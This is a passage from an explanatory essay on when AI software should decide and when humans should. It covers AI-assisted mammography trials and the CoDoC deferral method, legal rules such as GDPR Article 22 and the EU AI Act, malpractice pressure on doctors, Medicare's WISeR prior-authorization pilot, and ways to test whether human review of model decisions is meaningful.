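The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. They often had good reason to, because in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a known location, the software had marked only the wrong place. With the software as second reader, arbitration also dismissed about 33 false alarms for every cancer it dismissed. Without arbitration, the clinics would have recalled almost 12% of healthy women.

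The final results were about as good as with two human readers but took less labour. People made 46% fewer screen readings, though they had to arbitrate 53% more cases. Better explanations of the software's alarms might preserve more of the early detections, but the study did not test that.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of the same arrangement in live screening, had similar results. Software and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls, according to the summary in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025).

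### MASAI: one reader for most scans

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Women in the control group had ordinary double reading.

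Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results after two years of follow-up:

| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without. This 12% fall could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the trial narrowly met its goal. The new procedure is therefore unlikely to be much worse on this measure, and it cut reading work by 44%.

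*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the trial also found 29% more cancers at screening, or 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have grown until the next screening, and others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Comparing the two groups' next screening results would help settle this.

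MASAI does not show that clinics can leave scans unread. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores.

### How CoDoC learns which scores to trust

A clinic that lets software decide some scans alone must know which of the software's answers to trust. The CoDoC method determines this from past cases, without changing the diagnostic software. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

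For each past case, CoDoC needs the software's score, the clinicians' opinion and the truth, which for breast cancer comes from a biopsy or later follow-up. It sorts the cases into four groups by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinicians thought so. For each group, it draws a smooth curve showing how common each score is. It uses these curves to estimate, at every score, how many cancers the clinicians would catch and how many false alarms they would raise if they decided instead of the software. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they would do better.

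In an invented example, the software treats any score above 0.6 as cancer, and the clinic considers a missed cancer as bad as 20 false alarms. The middle columns show what would change if clinicians decided:

| Score | Software's answer | Cancers found | False alarms | Better decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | No cancer | +1 | +200 | Software |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | No cancer | +10 | +100 | Clinicians |
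| 0.6 to 0.8 | Cancer | −3 | −150 | Clinicians |
| 0.8 to 1 | Cancer | −8 | −40 | Software |

In the second row, the clinicians would find ten more cancers than the software, which are worth 200 false alarms, and would cause only 100 more false alarms. In the third, they would miss three more cancers, worth 60 false alarms, but avoid 150 false alarms. If the system defers scores from 0.3 to 0.8 to the clinicians, it finds seven more cancers than the software alone and causes 50 fewer false alarms.

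The smoothing matters because screening records contain few cancers. Without it, the edges of the deferral range could depend on a handful of women, and many different edges would fit the past cases equally well. With plenty of data, a direct search for the best edges gave nearly the same results as CoDoC. In a US dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from, CoDoC did better than the direct search on new cases.

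Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

They report that CoDoC had 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false negative rate, though the specificities in the table imply about 21% fewer. They also report 66% less work for clinicians. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

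The researchers got these results by recalculating old decisions, without changing anyone's care. They assumed that clinicians would judge the deferred scans exactly as they had when those scans were mixed in with all the others. The galaxy experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because people's accuracy changed with the mix of images they saw.

CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial products that read chest X-rays from tuberculosis clinics in Dhaka. Deferring to a radiologist did not improve the other two, which were the most accurate. Even when the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral ranges and learn from the test answers, it barely improved on those two products alone, so no rule based only on their scores could have helped much.

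Deferral can be more useful when software moves to a new hospital. One mammography model became less accurate on a US population absent from its training data. After CoDoC learned new ranges from local cases, the combined system was better than both the model and the radiologists, even in a test where CoDoC learned from only 40 cases.

### Clearing the safest scans and flagging the riskiest

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested a simpler rule with two thresholds. Software scores each scan, clears those below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one as suspicious. Radiologists decide on the scans in between, without seeing the software's output.

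The study used about 1.2 million German mammograms, but most of them served to develop the software. The main test used 82,851 examinations from two clinics that had contributed nothing to its development:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Healthy scans cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
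| Deferral, set for fewer false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

(The last column gives each figure as a share of scans, weighted to resemble a normal screening population.) The software was worse than the average radiologist overall but better on the scans where it was confident. At the main setting, the combination therefore had higher sensitivity and specificity than either alone.

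This was also a simulation on old records. It assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the software, including the wrong ones. It left out interval cancers, so every cancer in the data was one that double reading had found. The sensitivities measure what share of those cancers a single reader or the software would have caught, but not how either would have done on cancers that both original readers missed.

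A later version of this software went into use at 12 German screening sites, where radiologists still made every decision. The PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, followed 461,818 women. The software tagged safe-looking scans as "normal". If a radiologist judged a scan harmless but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were nearly the same. Its alerts led radiologists to 204 of the 1,679 cancers they found with its help. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and some preferred to use it on scans it had already tagged as normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but the comparison is still weaker than a randomised one.

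PRAIM also gives some idea of what would happen if nobody read the "normal" scans. Among 154,891 such scans in the software group, radiologists found 20 cancers. Counting those as missed, the researchers estimated that detection would still be 16.7% higher than without the software, instead of 17.6%, and that recalls would fall by 15%.

The loss may be larger than 20 cancers. Radiologists in the control group, who did not use the software, found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that it would have tagged as normal. That is 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the software group. Chance or the choice of scans could explain part of the difference, but the tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They typically spent 16 seconds on a scan with the tag and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert.

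### Leaving two-thirds of scans unread

A Spanish study of 31,301 women went a step further. In one of its two procedures, software alone cleared the low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The other procedure was standard double reading. Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba led the study, and *Nature Medicine* published it in March 2026. These figures come from a news report by Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*:

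| | Double reading | Software clears low-risk scans |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 48 | 55 |
| Reading workload | 100% | 36.4% |

Detection and recalls both rose by about 15%. For every 1,000 women, the new procedure recalled seven more and found one more cancer, so six of the extra recalls were false alarms. Under both procedures, 13% of recalled women had cancer. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much an earlier diagnosis helps that one woman. For the clinic, seven more assessments are a small burden compared with roughly 1,270 fewer readings, unless its assessment clinics are already full.

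The increase in cancers detected doesn't show that leaving scans unread was safe. The software never recalls anyone in this design, so every recall came from the third of scans that radiologists read. The increase must come from the advice they received on those scans, because leaving scans unread can only reduce detection. If the advice had led radiologists to detect 1.2 more cancers per 1,000, and 0.2 had been missed because scans went unread, the study would have reported the same increase of 1.0.

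Results also differed by type of scan. With ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 13 per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays, both stayed about the same, and the workload still fell by 65.5%.

Allegretto reports a p-value below 0.001 for the rise in detection. A difference of one cancer per 1,000 between two separate groups of 15,650 women could easily be due to chance, so the study probably used both procedures on every woman's scan. If so, the standard readings protected women whose scans the software had wrongly cleared, but women at a clinic that adopted the new procedure would not have that protection.

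### Finding cancers among scans nobody read

The best estimate of what an unread pile would contain comes from Norway. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ranked about a million old scans by the software's score and counted the cancers among the lowest-scoring ones:

| Share of scans left unread | Cancers that radiologists had found | Interval cancers |
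|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) |

With 70% of scans left unread, the clinics would have missed 107 cancers that their radiologists had caught, or one for every 6,650 unread scans. Sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%. Both radiologists had found 12 of these cancers at least moderately suspicious. Misses become much more frequent as the software handles more scans. Between 70% and 90%, the clinics would have missed one such cancer for every 640 or so additional unread scans.

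Radiologists had already missed the interval cancers, so leaving those scans unread would not lose any of them, though it would end the chance of catching them with better reading. But 344 interval cancers were in the 3% of scans that the software rated most suspicious. If alerts led radiologists to find a third of those, the gain would make up for the 107 losses.

A clinic using such a system would be slow to learn which cancers it had missed. It would find out when a woman noticed a lump, or when her next screening or a scan for another reason revealed the cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 interval cancers in women who had had breast surgery or had markers in place from a biopsy. Eight were found as lumps, nine on magnetic resonance scans for women at high risk, and one by accident on a chest scan. The software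 had given eight of the 18 mammograms a low score.

Rereading a random sample, the usual audit for a deferral system, works badly here because the cancers are rare. A clinic that left 35,000 scans a year unread would expect about five visible cancers among them. Checking 5% of those scans would find one roughly every four years. The clinic would do better to match all its unread scans against a cancer registry, then have radiologists review the scans of women who were later diagnosed.

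That second look is necessary because an interval cancer does not always mean that the earlier scan was misread. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and judged that 17% had been clear misses and 41% had not been visible at all on the earlier scan.

Allegretto's report contains no interval-cancer results for the Spanish study, and those results may be inconclusive when they come. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 31,301 women would have about 55 interval cancers, and MASAI's estimate was imprecise even with 175. Until a larger trial follows women whose scans no doctor read, the case for leaving scans unread rests mainly on old records and on what radiologists found in PRAIM.

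The threshold for clearing a scan also needs local checks. Kelly and colleagues ran their software at 12 London sites without letting it affect care, using thresholds they had set on scans from around 2016. The software flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, more than twice as many as the first human readers did, and the researchers had to reset it after about two weeks. A shift toward fewer recalls would be more dangerous in a system that clears scans, because nobody would notice the missed cancers for months or years.

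### Where else this could work

Mammography suits deferral because clinics take nearly the same images of every woman and ask one narrow question about them. There are many past cases with known outcomes, and if the software misses a cancer, the next screening may catch it. But the software that Warren and colleagues tested had to exclude 8.7% of cases, including women with breast implants, and a clinic would still need two people to read those.

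Screening for diabetic eye disease shares most of these features. In 2018 US regulators cleared a test for it that needs no doctor to interpret the images. Software examines photographs of the retina and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. A false alarm leads to an examination rather than directly to treatment, and the repeat test can catch disease the software missed.

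Chest X-rays are harder to automate because doctors look for many things at once. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that a radiologist who checks an X-ray for tuberculosis may notice another disease that the software was not built to detect. If software clears the X-ray without a radiologist, the patient loses the chance to have that disease found, and a study that counts only tuberculosis will not record the loss.

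A patient with a suspected clot in the lung is already ill and cannot wait for another round. The treating doctor also knows things that the scan doesn't show, such as how quickly the patient is getting worse. Software could still put urgent scans at the front of the queue without making the final decision.

Open-ended diagnosis lacks nearly all the features that help in screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* separates image-reading tasks from those in which a doctor must turn unstructured information into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. General-purpose language models can attempt the second kind, and tests on written cases can show whether they name the right disease more often than doctors do. But someone has already chosen the facts in a written case, whereas in a consultation the doctor has to decide what to ask and examine, and those choices affect the information the model gets.

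A deferral rule for such work would also need to estimate how likely the model and the doctor are to be right across thousands of conditions, many too rare to provide enough past cases. For many patients, no later test shows who was right, because treatment begins at once and an illness may improve for other reasons. A hospital could start with narrower decisions within the consultation, such as whether a mole needs a biopsy, where it can check the answer and measure how often the doctor and the model are right.

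## When a human should decide for reasons other than accuracy

The deferral rules above are designed mainly for accuracy, but many people think a human should make some decisions even when a model would get them right more often. A human can explain a decision, listen to the person it affects, answer for the result, and weigh things the model does not predict. However, requiring a human to make these decisions leads to more errors. In the earlier example of a thousand loan files, giving the analysts the 200 files in band C adds ten wrong decisions.

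### Giving reasons

An unexplained score is much harder to challenge than a judge's decision. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons, and a higher court can overturn a decision that rests on a factual mistake or on something judges may not consider.

But the reasons people give may not be their real ones. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges became harsher toward defendants after someone else was arrested for a violent crime. No judge would cite that arrest as a reason to detain an unrelated defendant, and many may not have noticed that it influenced them. With Kentucky's points-based tool, anyone could check that a pending case had added 7 points to a defendant's score.

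The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes a similar comparison in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He argues that human minds are opaque too, and that the usual arguments do not support a general right to have a human decide. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one that also respects privacy, equality and due process.

A stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the decision. A judge who detains someone for having no fixed address must explain releasing the next homeless defendant, and an appeal court can reject the reason. But a court could get much the same benefit from a model with published factors and a right of appeal to a judge. The need for reasons is therefore a better argument for having a human hear appeals than for having one make every initial decision.

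### Being heard

Research on courts and policing, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, has found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a chance to speak. A hearing can also bring out facts missing from the file.

A hearing before a human is worth little if it cannot change the result. The city's judges usually made up their minds beforehand, so defendants had little chance to influence the decision even though a human made it. Someone facing jail might also prefer an accurate decision to a courteous one.

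A hearing on request costs less than human review of every case, because few approved applicants would ask for one. Take the lender that loses $10,000 on a default and makes $1,000 on a good loan. Suppose 50 of the applicants its software refused ask for a person, and an analyst approves 20 of them. If 18 repay and two default, the lender gains $18,000 and loses $20,000. Lending to the 18 good applicants its software had refused has cost it $2,000 plus the analyst's time. A lender that cared only about profit would not offer this review, but a legislature might decide it was worth the money.

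### Answering for the result

Voters can remove an elected judge, and a licensing board can stop a doctor from practising. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, opposes licensing AI as a doctor, as the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* suggests. Nobody can punish a model, although the company that sells it can pay damages and correct a fault for every future patient.

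When a human and a model share a decision, the human can blame the model, and the company that sells the model can blame the human. Albright found signs that judges use lenient recommendations to deflect blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Giving a human the final decision for the sake of accountability makes sense only if that person controls the result.

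### Weighing aims outside the prediction

Even if a model predicts rearrest better than a judge, its prediction is not enough to decide whether to jail someone. Suppose two defendants each have a 20% chance of a new arrest, and one of them is the only carer of two children. Jailing the carer would do more harm, so a judge could reasonably release the carer and detain the other. In a study that counted only rearrests, these decisions would look inconsistent.

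One reply is that a court should write such aims into the loss function. It could publish a higher detention threshold for carers and apply it to all of them. Leaving the matter to each judge allows mercy but also prejudice, as when Kentucky judges treated Black defendants rated "moderate" risk more harshly than others with the same rating.

That reply works only for aims that somebody thought of beforehand. No legislature can list every circumstance that might matter, and a deferral rule cannot account for one that nobody recorded. The person affected can often recognise such a circumstance, which is another reason to let people ask for a human to decide. Unlike the other arguments, this one does not require accepting more mistakes, because it is about what should count as a mistake.

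### Why required oversight often fails

Governments often respond to these concerns by requiring a human to oversee the software. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require staff to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies ask of them. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong recommendations, and when they override the software, they often do it badly, as most of the city's judges did. Green argues that the policies can also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a poor algorithm and then blame its staff for the results. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their staff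 can oversee it, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before they start using it.

Human discretion has a more mixed record than this criticism suggests. Judges in Dane County would have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often if they had simply followed the PSA, and suppliers with more freedom to adjust credit limits had fewer late payments. But nobody could have predicted those successes from a policy's wording, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

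### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A lender that refuses applicants automatically must therefore meet one of these three conditions. Article 22 does not apply if an analyst really makes the decision.

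However, an analyst's signature is not enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a complaint against SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, by a loan applicant whom a bank had turned down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's step had counted as a decision, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

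The ruling does not set a percentage at which a score becomes a decision. In February 2025 the same court ruled that a company must explain in an understandable way how it used a person's data, and that providing a formula is not enough. The UK has since loosened its version of Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

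The EU's AI Act also regulates the design of the system. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and many medical devices, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Institutions that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require a human to make each decision, so it allows deferral.

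Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

US law contains no general right to a human decision. A lender that refuses a credit application must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, normally within 30 days. "Your score was too low" does not count as a specific reason. The duty is the same whether a person or a model decides, so the applicant is entitled to an explanation but not to a hearing. Some states go further in health insurance. Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR Model to target waste* mentions laws in Illinois and California on how insurers may use automated tools to judge whether care is medically necessary.

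The best-known sentencing case is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge who had seen Eric Loomis's high-risk scores from COMPAS sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that nobody outside the company that made COMPAS could examine its formula. The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that justify the sentence on their own, and the report containing the scores must include a warning about the tool's weaknesses.

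These limits work only if judges can see a score without letting it influence the sentence. Loomis's judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody can check that. The wildlife experiment suggests that people find a prediction hard to ignore once they have seen it.

### How liability pushes doctors to follow the model

A doctor may have every legal right to disagree with software and still be afraid to. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed something on a scan, then decided whether the radiologist was liable. These are the results for a missed brain bleed, using figures from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates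 legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025):

| What participants read about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| AI also found no bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In a similar case about a missed lung cancer, 79% of participants sided with the patient when AI had found the cancer. They read short written cases, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate.

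It can be reasonable to blame a doctor more for ignoring a correct warning, but a jury sees only the warnings that turned out to be correct. In the British second-reader study, nearly all the alarms that arbitrators dismissed were false, and only the few that pointed to real cancers could have led to lawsuits like these. Telling jurors how often the software raises false alarms gives them some idea of the cases they don't see. Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the software's error rate.

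The doctor's easiest protection is to order another test. Most of the burden, including the worry, falls on the patient, while the doctor avoids a possible lawsuit. Suppose a radiologist would normally accept the legal risk of dismissing a faint mark with a 2% chance of being a bleed. If a missed bleed is as likely as before to lead to a lawsuit, but the chance of losing rises from 56% to 73%, dismissing a mark with about a 1.5% chance of being a bleed now carries the same legal risk, so the radiologist will follow some of the software's alarms without believing them.

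Clinics can reduce this pressure by having radiologists look at each scan twice. In a follow-up experiment, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had looked twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The second look takes some of the time the software was supposed to save.

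The pressure also depends on what other doctors would have done. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. When AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans gave an average of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When AI had recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The German groups showed the same pattern. A doctor who rejects AI advice is therefore safer when a treatment guideline supports the decision, but a radiologist who reads a scan differently from the AI may have no such guideline.

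Keeping a human in charge can also protect the company that makes the software. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death after heart screening, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect doctors who use AI products as intended, and to make hospitals and insurers responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. But a doctor with complete protection would have less reason to check the software's answers, so the laws should not protect doctors who accept those answers carelessly.

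### Who decides in Medicare's pilot?

Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, is testing AI to review certain treatments before it pays for them. The pilot, called WISeR, began in six states in January 2026. It covers services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A private company in each state handles the reviews.

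The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", makes every refusal. A representative of Humata, one of the contractors, told HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, that the company's software only flags requests it cannot clear. As described, this resembles the federal mortgage scorecard, which never refuses anyone by itself.

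CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes a slightly different process, in which the company determines that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria, and its clinician must then review the request and "confirm" this before the refusal goes out. Someone who checks a conclusion is more prone to automation bias than someone who starts with an open question.

Patients can have yet another view of who made the decision. In *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026), Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle, says he learned after a third refusal that AI had made the decision. If the company followed the rules, a clinician had reviewed each refusal. Both accounts could be accurate, because a clinician may have agreed with the software without Magnuson seeing any sign of it.

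CMS requires refusal letters to explain the decision in detail, but some did not. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warnings that CMS sent to four of the six contractors in early 2026. CMS told the Washington State contractor that providers had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and questioned its pattern of denials. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. The contractors that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

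The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, came closer to the patients' view in May 2026. It concluded that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims from Medicare to the companies. That conclusion does not establish whether software or staff make the decisions within each company.

The companies also have a reason to refuse. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that they can earn a share of the savings from each valid refusal. They lose that payment if the refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal. CMS also audits their accuracy and cuts the pay of those that do badly. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. But to use Medicare's formal appeals, a doctor must first provide the treatment and submit a claim that Medicare will deny. If the patient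 gives up instead, only an audit is likely to catch a wrong refusal.

The pilot has reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study that compared the pilot states with others over the first six months. Steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the pilot. Some of the lost treatments were probably the wasteful ones CMS intended to cut, but we can't tell from the totals how many patients went without care they needed. Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks.

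In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, and the pilot was still running in November. Data on how long clinicians spend on each flagged request and how many of those requests they approve would be strong evidence of who decides.

### Testing whether the final say is real

The same figures are useful for any institution that claims a human makes the final decision. Time is the easiest to check. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of some 300,000 refusals. Cigna disputed the report's description of its process. No single minimum suits every task, since a radiologist may need only seconds for a clear scan. But an auditor can compare the time reviewers spend with the time they take without the model. Staffing also limits how long reviewers can spend on each case. A clinician who signs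 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 72 seconds for each.

Reviewers also need information besides the model's answer, or they have nothing to check it against. The Chinese loan officers could question each applicant, whereas Kentucky's judges heard little more than a risk level.

A reviewer's formal power to depart from the model can mean little if using it is burdensome or risky. An auditor should ask whether reviewers have to justify disagreeing in writing but not agreeing, whether their pay depends on following the software, and who takes the blame if a departure goes wrong. A doctor who is allowed to disagree with the model, for example, may be reluctant to do so for fear of liability.

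Finally, reviewers should sometimes depart from the model, and for good reasons. The override rate alone is not enough. Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Departures | Justified departures | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Departs at random | 40 | 2 | 86 |
| Departs with skill | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The last two reviewers override the model equally often, but one adds 36 errors and the other removes 20. An institution can tell them apart by adding old cases with known outcomes and deliberately wrong recommendations to their workload. A reviewer who misses all 20 planted errors probably catches fewer than one in seven real ones. The test should also include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

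An institution cannot tell from outcomes whether every departure from the AI's recommendation was justified. A judge may be right to release someone who cares for two children, even if police later arrest that person again. For such cases, the institution needs a written reason from the reviewer and an independent panel to judge whether the reason was good. If its reviewers fail these tests, the institution should treat its decisions as automated and give the people affected the explanation and appeal that automated decisions require.
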